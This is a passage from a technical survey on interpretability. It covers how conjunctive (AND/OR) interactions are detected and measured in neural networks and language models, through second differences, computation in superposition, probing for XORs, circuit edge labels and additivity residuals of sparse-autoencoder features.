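The other fix is to compare outputs instead of taking derivatives. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes the second difference, divided by the sizes of the two input changes, as a discrete version of the mixed second derivative. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) calls it a secant approximation of the Hessian. When the input changes are large, the second difference includes the effects of every kink and jump between the compared inputs, so it works for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK.

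The second difference still depends on how the other inputs are set. Tsang and colleagues compute it once with all the other inputs present and once with all of them absent, then average the squares of the two values. Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, as they do when pairs in a 2-of-3 gate get a Shapley interaction score of zero. But it also discards the sign, which distinguishes an AND from an OR, so it is better to keep the two signed values.

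Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that using only two settings assumes nothing important happens in between. A threshold gate can break this assumption. Suppose five inputs each contribute 0.35 and the threshold is 1.0, so that any three are enough. With the other three inputs present, removing one or both of the tested pair leaves the feature on, and each removal lowers the activation by 0.35. With the other three absent, the feature stays off whether or not the pair is present. Both second differences are 0, so the test misses the gate.

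They also disagree with methods such as Integrated Hessians about what a pair's score should mean. The words "bad" and "awful" in a review are redundant, so their interaction is positive, but a reader would expect the pair to have a negative score. They therefore use the second difference only to detect groups, and score each group by its joint effect on the baseline. This score is reasonable for explaining a prediction to a user, but the interaction is more useful for identifying a gate.

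Exact measurements can also be used to correct gradient estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly, find the median error of the gradient estimates, and shift the estimates for all the unmeasured components by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time for exact measurements alone. The exact measurements include the effect of any threshold, but the study covered only single components, not pairs.

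### Derivatives and JumpReLU features

One can work out Integrated Hessians for JumpReLU features by treating the jump at the threshold as a very steep ramp. For any activation a(h) that depends only on the sum h of the contributions c_i, with a zero baseline and no bias, the entry for two different inputs is

Γ_ij = (c_i c_j / h²) × [a(h) − ∫₀^h a(w)/w dw]

For an active JumpReLU feature with threshold θ, a(w)/w is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The bracket is then h − (h − θ) = θ, so

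Γ_ij = c_i c_j θ / h²

Two contributions of 0.6 give these values under the two thresholds used earlier:

| Interaction of the pair | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, both entries | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Second difference | 1.2 | 0 |

The 0.05 comes from near the start of the path, where both inputs have less than a sixth of their full strength and, for part of that stretch, the feature needs both of them to reach 0.1. Integrated Hessians counts this joint dependence, although that dependence doesn't affect what happens when one input is removed completely. Such weak inputs may never occur. If the sources are also JumpReLU features, their activations are either 0 or above their own thresholds, so the path runs through values they cannot take.

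The difference is larger with more inputs. If five inputs contribute 0.3 each, the feature needs all five at a threshold of 1.4 and any four at a threshold of 1.0. Integrated Hessians gives each pair 0.11 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The second difference, taken with the other three inputs present, is +1.5 in the first case and −0.9 in the second, so only the second difference shows that the pair is conjunctive in the first case and redundant in the second.

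Derivatives therefore add little for a single transcoder feature whose contributions and threshold are known, because simple arithmetic gives the second difference. Integrated Hessians is more useful when two features affect a distant output through many smooth steps, such as the original model's MLPs and attention layers, and a signed score for every pair is enough. SmoothHess suits a ReLU transcoder when the question is about modest changes in activation. Its gradient-only estimate requires a function without jumps, so for a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0, it would return the curvature of ReLU(h − 1) and miss the jump, as Integrated Gradients does.

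## How many ANDs a network can compute at once

Most of the gates described so far have their own unit, such as a transcoder feature with its own threshold. A model's MLP can instead spread many ANDs over the same neurons. In theory, a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons, but an AND that a researcher can read from the activations may not affect the model's behaviour.

### Storing features and computing with them

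A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more features than that, along directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small ReLU networks with sparse inputs. The cost is interference: a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the other active features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the smallest average squared interference that any linear readout of F features can achieve:

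(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.0009, so each active feature typically disturbs the readout of another by about 0.03. That does little harm if only a few features are active at once, and in that case the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

Computing new features from stored ones takes more neurons than storing features does. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any list of k pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to specify the list, which is on the order of k log k. A layer of d neurons has about d² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight it can compute at most on the order of d²/log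 d ANDs. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit.

### The universal AND problem

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, set a different task, the universal AND. A single layer receives m on/off inputs, at most s of them active at once, and must compute the AND of each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. An AND counts as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs comes within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. This is stricter than requiring a threshold to separate "on" from "off", which could leave a gap too small for the next layer to combine the result with anything else.

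The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The construction of Hänni and colleagues shares neurons instead:

1. Connect each input to each neuron with probability p. A connection has a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron with j active inputs then outputs j − 1, or 0 if j is 0.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

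Each neuron is a threshold gate that needs any two of its inputs, so no neuron belongs to a particular pair. To put illustrative numbers in, take 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05. There are 499,500 pairs, about 50 for every neuron. Each neuron connects to about 50 inputs, and about 25 neurons connect to both members of any given pair. The average readout depends on how many inputs outside the pair are active:

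| Active members of the pair | 1 other input active | 5 others | 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Second difference | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

With r other inputs active, the second difference is (1 − p)^r, the probability that none of them connects to a given neuron. If none does, the neuron computes the AND of the pair exactly. If at least one does, that input cancels the bias of −1, and the neuron adds the pair. The construction needs sparse inputs because the shared AND gate turns into a sum as more of them become active.

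A smaller p reduces the interference, but it also leaves fewer neurons for each pair. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons, enough that even the unluckiest pair has a reliable average. The error then shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a fixed s, these widths are enough, leaving out constants and powers of log m:

| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| All pairs, with a separate dimension for each input | 1/ε² |
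| All pairs, with the inputs in superposition | √m/ε² |
| A circuit of many layers, with m gates in each | m^(2/3) |

Inputs in superposition require more neurons because every neuron also receives interference from features it doesn't connect to. In a deep circuit, the errors would grow from layer to layer, so the construction alternates AND layers with layers that reduce them. The deep-circuit result holds for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, while the first two results hold for every sparse input.

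*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that the first two widths don't break Adler and Shavit's limit, even though there are about m²/2 ANDs, because the tasks differ. The universal AND is always the same list, so the weights don't have to record which ANDs to compute. That information is in the readouts, and the neuron count doesn't include their weights. A later layer that uses particular ANDs has to supply those weights.

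The bounds are also not very informative about layers of realistic size. For the first task, the full expression is log⁸ m/ε², and Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. For an error of 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies the first number by 100, which makes the construction in the proof five times as large as using one neuron per pair. The proof doesn't fix the constants, so the actual size at which its construction starts to need fewer neurons could differ from what these figures suggest.

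### What small networks learn

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the universal AND to see whether they would learn this construction. The main experiments had 100 inputs, exactly 3 of them active on each example, and only 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own dimension, so the inputs weren't in superposition. Almost all pairs are inactive on any one example, so Newgas weighted the loss to give equal importance to pairs with neither, one or both members active.

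The networks solved the task, but with a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: both weights positive (A), only the first positive (B1), only the second positive (B2), or both negative (C). With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, they give

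| Class | Neither active | Only the first | Only the second | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Combining the four classes differently gives any other two-input gate.

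Newgas estimates that the noise variance grows as s²/d for the dense circuit and as s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction, so the dense circuit is less noisy when few inputs are active. The estimate involves several approximations, and the contrast is less clear at the size of the experiments. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for p gives 0.67 with natural logarithms and more than 1 with base 2, so the "sparse" construction wouldn't be sparse either. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation across many neurons. The networks kept the dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

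Training often failed to find an AND when 10 or more inputs were active, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output roughly 0.4(x1 + x2), a plain sum.

A different task produced a sparser solution. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on logical formulas such as an OR of a particular list of ANDs. The two inputs of each AND came to share a small set of neurons, each of which computed that AND, much as in Adler and Shavit's construction. When the formulas grew so long that these sets overlapped too much, accuracy broke down, and the networks didn't seem to have another strategy.

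The loss function also affects how many functions a network learns to compute. An earlier toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. The network then computed only half of the functions when trained with the usual squared error. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 approximately, using 5 to 7 neurons for each. These functions take one input each, so they aren't ANDs, and language models train on neither loss, but the results show that a network with room to share neurons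 doesn't always do so.

### Random layers contain readable ANDs

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable without training. The readout adds the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others, the same pattern of signs as in Newgas's table. If both inputs are active, two weights of the same sign push a neuron further from zero than two of opposite signs, so the first group has the larger average output. If only one input is active, its effect doesn't depend on the sign of the other's weight, and the two groups cancel. Newgas saw something similar when training only the readout on top of a frozen random layer. The trained circuit's two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor compared with the random layer.

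This undermines evidence from linear probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. If a probe can find any AND in a random layer, finding one in a trained model doesn't show that training built it or that later layers use it. The evidence is even weaker for ANDs because the probe can compute the AND itself. If a model only stores two features, each 0 or 1, along separate directions, a probe can add them and put its cutoff between 1 and 2.

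### The dispute over XORs

XOR is a harder test because no cutoff on a weighted sum of two features can produce it. Rohin Shah suggested that language models often make the XOR of two features readable even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024) tried to refute this but ended up agreeing, in the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

Marks took statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front, and trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether the text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It was almost perfectly accurate, as were probes for several similarly arbitrary combinations.

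This would be worrying if XORs were as prominent as ordinary features. Suppose someone trains a probe for feature a on texts where b is always absent. On those texts, a and "a XOR b" are identical, but when b is present they are opposites. A probe that relied equally on both would do no better than chance on texts where b is present. In practice, probes often work on new data. For example, a probe for true statements that Marks trained on the "Alice" examples also worked on the "Bob" ones.

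Marks tested whether the XORs could be accidents of a large network by shuffling LLaMA's weights. The probe's accuracy then rose no higher than 75%, which an OR can reach because it matches XOR in three of the four cases. One commenter objected that a shuffled model lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces, so the test can't rule out that the XORs are a by-product of training. Another tried random networks on artificial data and found readable XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature, as real activations may.

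Marks leaned towards a different explanation. The model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the combination of a and b, and a probe can pool them. A commenter proposed that the two features interfere, for instance by competing for the same attention heads, so that the model writes a slightly differently when b is present. Newgas later suggested that the XORs come free with other gates. The algebra supports this, since

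a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

and any layer that makes the AND readable alongside its inputs makes the XOR readable as well. In Newgas's circuit, reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3 on the four classes, against 4 for a single input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour the single input, which could explain why probes still generalise.

The effect also has limits. One commenter reported, with low confidence, at most 75% accuracy for a similar XOR in another model. Another proved that reading every XOR of n features, including those of three or more, takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, too few for even 25 features. The pairwise XORs are still a good reason not to assume that a successful probe has found a mechanism.

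### What to expect in language models

These results make it implausible that a language model lacks room for ANDs, since the limit grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. They don't show that predicting text requires many ANDs or that training produces them. The theory also assumes on/off features, only a few of which are active at once, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

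If a model shares neurons in this way, searching neuron by neuron will probably miss its ANDs. In the example with 25 neurons per pair, ablating one neuron lowers the readout by only about 0.04. A sparse dictionary could represent such an AND as one feature, but Hänni and colleagues warn that dictionaries may also pick up features that the model never uses.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) measured this gap for a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the probe into dictionary features. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Ablating those that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

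A similar experiment could test whether a model uses an AND. One would record the activations for all four combinations of the two inputs, take the second difference of these vectors, and subtract it from the activations in the run with both inputs present. This removes the interaction and leaves the separate effects in place. If the edit changes the model's answer more than a random edit of the same size does, later layers depend on the interaction.

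## How much conjunctive computation has been measured in language models

Measurements of interactions inside language models range from about a third of the connections in a circuit to a few per cent of the variation in a model's output. These figures are shares of different things, so they don't contradict one another, and none of them is a count of the AND gates in a model.

### Gates among the edges of a circuit

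In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to counting gates. They treat the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small as nodes, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so the answer could be Mary or John.

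They find one circuit by noising, which tends to miss the inputs to an OR, and another by denoising, which tends to miss those to an AND. They then label each edge by where it appears:

| Circuit that contains the edge | Label |
|---|---|
| Noising only | AND |
| Denoising only | OR |
| Both | ADDER |

To test the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same node, 30 times for each node, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

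Part of this follows from the labelling, since an OR edge is one that the noising search found unimportant. It is more informative that removing a second AND edge has little further effect once the first is gone. The ADDER result is harder to interpret because KL divergence isn't additive. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits, so removing two equal inputs to a plain sum produces about four times the divergence of removing one, instead of twice.

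The labels also don't cover gates such as the 2-of-3 threshold. Changing one input to such a gate at a time has no effect, so a method that scores edges separately will omit those inputs from both circuits.

Still, the labels fit well with earlier findings about the IOI circuit. The AND gates that Chen and colleagues found usually take inputs from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated sequences, needs input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and one that records the previous token. The OR gates take nearly all their inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. The final output is an ADDER of three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer.

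*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports that last label but also shows how misleading it can be. In the same model, removing the three name movers separately lowers the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.30, and removing them together lowers it by 0.28, so the three heads look additive. But the full preference is 2.57, and removing all three lowers it by only 11% because backup heads take over. With the backups added to the set, the joint effect was far from the sum of the separate effects, while a random set of heads the same size was roughly additive.

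### Proportions that depend on the search method

The share of AND edges depends on how one looks for the circuit. Chen and colleagues used three search methods on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges:

- ACDC removes edges one after another and keeps each one whose removal has an effect above a threshold. It gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges.
- EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients and keeps the largest. It gave far fewer OR edges.
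- EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once. It gave few AND edges and few OR edges, and mostly ADDER edges.

Their explanation for EdgePruning is that it optimises the effect of each edge. An AND with two inputs needs two edges but has only one effect, so each edge contributes half as much as an edge that produces the same effect alone, and the method is more likely to prune it. A low share of ANDs can therefore reflect a bias in the search method.

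The equal shares under ACDC are not strong evidence either. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it contains additive edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method wrongly labels them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size, but this also forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be about equal. If both circuits have 100 edges and share 60, there are 40 AND edges and 40 OR edges, whatever the model computes. The published proportions are for a circuit that combines both searches, so the numbers needn't match exactly, but a near match is weak evidence about GPT-2.

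The evidence that OR gates exist is better. A noising search keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, so its result should vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds. On the IOI task, EdgePruning circuits of 1,000 edges differed from one another by about 90 more edges when the search used noising alone than when it used both noising and denoising.

ADDER gates contributed the most to the output by a clear margin, and AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. So AND edges account for less than a third of the effect even where they make up a third of the edges.

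*Navigating by Old Maps*, by some of the same researchers, applies the labels to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It writes each task's circuit as a logical formula and uses a solver to find clauses on which two tasks conflict. It also finds that fine-tuning moves the important attention components substantially, even on tasks the model had already mastered. The MLP components change less. Any count of gates may therefore be inaccurate after further training.

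### Functions from one feature to another

Heads and MLPs are large units, and a single MLP can contain many gates. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) looked inside the MLPs of three small Pythia models. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 active features per token. Besides reconstruction error, training penalised the Jacobian between the two sets of features, which encouraged each output feature to depend on few input features.

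They then picked an active input feature and an active output feature, and varied the input feature over its normal range while holding all other input features at their values on that token. In a sample of 10,000 of the resulting input-output functions, 88% were linear, 10% were shaped like a JumpReLU, and 2% were neither. They also subtracted 1 from the input feature, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted.

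This is good evidence that a local slope can predict the effect of a large change in one feature. It is not evidence that features combine additively, because a product passes the same test. With x2 held at 3, the product x1x2 is 3x1, which is a straight line. The standard AND gate can pass too. For x1 between 0 and 1, three functions look like this:

| Function | With x2 held at 1 | With x2 held at 0 |
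|---|---|---|
| Sum, x1 + x2 | x1 + 1 | x1 |
| Product, x1x2 | x1 | 0 |
| AND, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1 | 0 |

Every entry is linear in x1, so the interaction appears only in a comparison between columns. The slope of the sum stays at 1, while the slopes of the product and the AND fall from 1 to 0. Farnik and colleagues vary one input in one context, so their test measures the curvature in x1, not the mixed derivative that defines an interaction. Repeating each scan with a second feature set to zero would provide the other column needed for the comparison.

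The functions with a JumpReLU shape are more suggestive. In the example of the feature with two contributions of 0.6 and a threshold of 1.0, if the second contribution stays at 0.6 while the first rises from zero, the output stays at 0 until the first reaches 0.4, then jumps to 1.0 and keeps rising. Some thresholded ANDs should therefore be among the 10%. But the same shape appears when an input is strong enough to activate the feature alone, or when a feature enters the top 32 by overtaking another. To find the gates, one would need to know how many output features have two or more inputs of this kind, and the 10% doesn't show this because it is a share of input-output pairs.

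The Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, with or without the penalty. This suggests that training gives each output feature relatively few strong inputs, so any gates would mostly be small.

### What single features leave unexplained

Detecting interactions requires changing several features together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, do this for the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They remove a random subset of the 16, leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including the autoencoder's error, and run the rest of the model. They then measure the model's behaviour, for example by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. This measurement is g(S), where S is the set of features that remain out of the 16.

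Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variation in g that the best fit with groups of up to r features fails to explain:

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best fit) / (variance of g)

SAR₁ is what remains after a separate effect for each feature, and SAR₂ is what remains after adding pairs. When each feature is present half of the time, this equals

SAR_r = Σ_{|B|>r} (1/4)^|B| × BI(B)² / (variance of g)

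where BI(B) is the Banzhaf interaction score of the group B. For simple gates, one can calculate the values by hand:

| Output | SAR₁ | SAR₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Any weighted sum | 0 | 0 |
| Two-input AND or OR | 0.33 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 |
| Three-input AND | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 2-of-3 threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Even a perfect AND has a residual of only a third, because the best additive fit captures the rest. The residual can be much smaller when the AND is one term in a larger sum. Suppose 14 features each add 0.5 to the output and the remaining two form an AND worth 1, which is an eighth of the total. SAR₁ is then 0.06. If all 16 features instead formed eight equal ANDs, it would be 0.33.

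Ma and colleagues estimated SAR₁ in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Most were in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the six behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact, and indirect object identification (IOI). For each prompt, they tested 384 subsets, fitted the additive model to 256 and evaluated it on the other 128. The median SAR₁ was above zero in all 57 combinations. Control outputs that were linear by construction gave residuals of about 10⁻¹³.

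Many of the residuals were small. At one fixed late layer in each of the three main models, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained roughly 92–98% of the variation. Residuals this small rule out a behaviour that consists mostly of ANDs among these features at that layer, but one or two strong gates could still be present, as in the example with 14 additive features.

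The medians were between 0.11 and 0.32 at early layers. They usually fell with depth, though the median for copying in Llama rose from 0.20 to 0.26. This decline is partly because later features have fewer layers left in which to interact before the output.

### Dictionary features and rotated directions

Ma and colleagues tested whether a small residual could arise only because the rest of the model is nearly linear in this region, which would make any set of directions combine additively. They mixed the 16 feature contributions into 16 others that span the same space and have the same total. The dictionary features had a lower median residual than the mixed ones in all 18 pairings of model and behaviour. The difference was sometimes large, as for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120), and sometimes negligible, as for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

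Dictionary features therefore tend to combine more simply than arbitrary directions do. But removing a mixed direction leaves parts of many features in proportions the model may rarely encounter. This could raise the residual for reasons that have little to do with normal computation.

### The gain from pairs

Adding a term for every pair of features improved predictions in all 18 pairings. Ma and colleagues ranked the held-out subsets by predicted effect, and the average correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. To check that the gain didn't come simply from having 120 extra coefficients, they replaced the pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms, and these models did worse in every case.

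The absolute gain is small because the additive ranking was already nearly right. The gain was much larger in a steering experiment, which added features to change the model's behaviour. The experiment used 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions for 1,024 combinations of directions. Separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation rose from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

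The improvement varied across the 14 subjects. Chemistry gained the most, rising from 0.32 to 0.71, but four subjects got worse, including law, which fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, pair terms can fit noise in the sample.

The steering experiment differs from the others in several ways, so its higher residual doesn't show that steering directions interact more strongly inside the model. One difference is that it measures accuracy, which applies a threshold to the logits. If the right answer has a logit 1.0 below a wrong answer's, and two directions each narrow the gap by 0.6, the model answers correctly only with both. Accuracy then shows an AND even though the directions' effects on the logits add.

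### What the residual leaves out

SAR squares every interaction, which removes the sign that distinguishes an AND from an OR. A residual of 0.05 could therefore come entirely from redundant features that compute no conjunction. The sign is easy to get wrong even when a study reports it. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablates the two features most specific to French. In some layers, removing both features worsens the model's predictions of French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The paper calls this synergy, but it is the pattern of an OR, in which each feature partly compensates when the other is removed.

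The residual also depends on which features are chosen. If one input to an AND is among the 16 and the other isn't, the second is always present, so the AND counts as a separate effect of the first. The same happens if the other input is at a different token. In Gemma-3 1B, raising the number of features from 6 to 20 increased the median residual for comparing numbers from 0.046 to 0.087. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine tests.

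### Features in transcoder graphs

Nobody appears to have published a count of the gates in attribution graphs, although the margins that would identify them are simple to compute. The nearest thing is a method for choosing which features to keep. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, study cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They rank features by a gradient estimate, then reconsider the ones near the cutoff by testing each with eight features that are already safely in. The synergy of features b and c is

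M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

where M is how much of the normal behaviour returns when the features in brackets are restored. Since M is measured from a baseline of zero, this is the second difference.

On the IOI task with 50 features per prompt, the adjustment reduced the KL divergence from the original model's output from 1.33 to 1.22 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 for Gemma. Keeping 25 more features helped about as much. With 200 features the adjustment made no difference, presumably because both members of most important pairs were already among the 200.

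The result suggests that some features matter mainly in combination, but it doesn't measure how many features form ANDs. The method takes the median synergy over the eight partners, so a feature that forms a perfect AND with just one of them scores zero. It also replaces negative values with zero, which hides redundancy. There are still signs of redundancy, since going from 50 to 200 features barely helped when the researchers chose features by patching them individually. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* links this to how little the transcoder's output changes when a single feature changes.

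### Interactions among words

A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University measures interactions between the words of a prompt without looking inside the model. The group's fullest account is *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026). The paper uses much the same method as Lou and colleagues, with ten words or phrases per sentence and a neutral embedding in place of each masked word. It covers 100 sentences and language models that include five sizes of Qwen2.5, several distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4.

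There are 2,048 possible terms, but few are large. Across all the models in the study, which also included image and 3D-shape classifiers, the average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of salient terms didn't change much with model size.

Other papers on the same kind of interaction report similar results. Qin and colleagues closely matched a model's outputs with the top 3% or 5% of terms. Lou and colleagues found the same steep decline in term size in newer models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, as did *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) across several models and datasets. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024), which includes GPT-3.5-Turbo among its models, reports that the number of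 salient terms grows roughly as n^κ for n words, with κ between 0.9 and 1.2. Going from 10 words to 20 would then about double the number of salient terms, while the number of possible word groups would rise from about a thousand to about a million.

However, the count of salient terms includes single words as well as conjunctions. A model that only added up the effects of ten words would have ten salient terms, so an average of 10.2 could come from a nearly additive model, though an average of 79.1 could not. The R² covers single words and groups together, so it doesn't show how much the groups contribute.

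The count also depends on the fitting procedure, which favors short descriptions. There are twice as many terms as outputs, so many solutions exist, and the procedure selects a sparse one that matches every output to within 2% of the typical difference between the outputs for the intact and fully masked sentence. Arbitrary outputs would not have such a sparse solution, so the sparsity does reflect something about the models.

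Zhang and colleagues argue that a model will have few salient terms if it meets two conditions. On average, its output must rise as more words become visible, and it must rise smoothly. They derive from these conditions an upper bound on the number of salient terms, which also depends on how far positive and negative terms cancel. The cancellation was moderate in language models. The coefficient that measures it is 0 when cancellation is complete, and was above 0.1 on 96.6% of samples. Because the conditions concern only averages over masked sentences, any system that satisfies them would have few salient terms, whatever its internal mechanism.

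Zhang and colleagues attribute the interactions to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons, and say that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network computes. An AND interaction between "not" and "bad" shows that the model combines the words somewhere, but this could happen in an attention score, an MLP neuron or the final softmax.

Interactions among a few words seem to be the most robust. When two language models predicted the same word from the same sentence, they shared single-word and two-word terms more than larger ones. The researchers also trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the effect of single inputs in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with only about a third of the effect of six-input groups. Large conjunctions may therefore come partly from memorisation, at least in image models.

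### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in what they combine, what they count as absent, and what they measure:

| Study | Inputs | Absent means | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLPs | Value on a changed prompt | KL divergence | About a third AND edges, or far fewer |
| Farnik and colleagues | One feature entering an MLP | Not tested for pairs | A feature leaving the MLP | 88% linear, 10% JumpReLU |
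| Ma and colleagues, removal | 16 features at one late layer | Zero | Mostly logit differences | 2–8% of variance not additive |
| Ma and colleagues, steering | 16 directions at 16 layers | Not added | Accuracy | 64% of variance not additive |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten words or phrases | Neutral embedding | Log-odds of a token | 10–79 salient terms |

A share of edges can't be converted into a share of variance, and neither can be converted into a number of terms. But some of the disagreement has identifiable causes.

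The choice of units may matter most. A feature can already be a conjunction, in which case its later effects may be purely additive. In the addition example, a researcher may find an AND when treating the final digits as inputs, but only an additive contribution to the answer when treating the "_6 + _9" feature as an input.

Dictionaries can also create conjunctions of this kind. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes "feature sharding", in which a dictionary has several features for colour instead of one. These features write nearly the same direction into the model, but each is active only in a certain context, such as a particular grammatical role. Each shard is an AND of colour and context, computed in its encoder. Only one shard is active on any one prompt, so ablating active features will not reveal the conjunction. A dictionary such as *PolySAE* (2026), whose decoder has explicit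 terms for pairs of features, could represent the same combination as an interaction.

The choice of baseline also affects which conjunctions can be detected. If a gate in the IOI circuit needs both the repeated name and something that the "John" and "Alice" prompts share, such as the grammar of the sentence, comparing those prompts makes it look like a single effect of the name. Setting features to zero can expose such a gate, but it also puts the model into less natural states.

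The output scale can itself add interactions, as KL divergence and accuracy do. Logit differences are the safest choice in the table because the model's last step before the logits is linear apart from normalisation.

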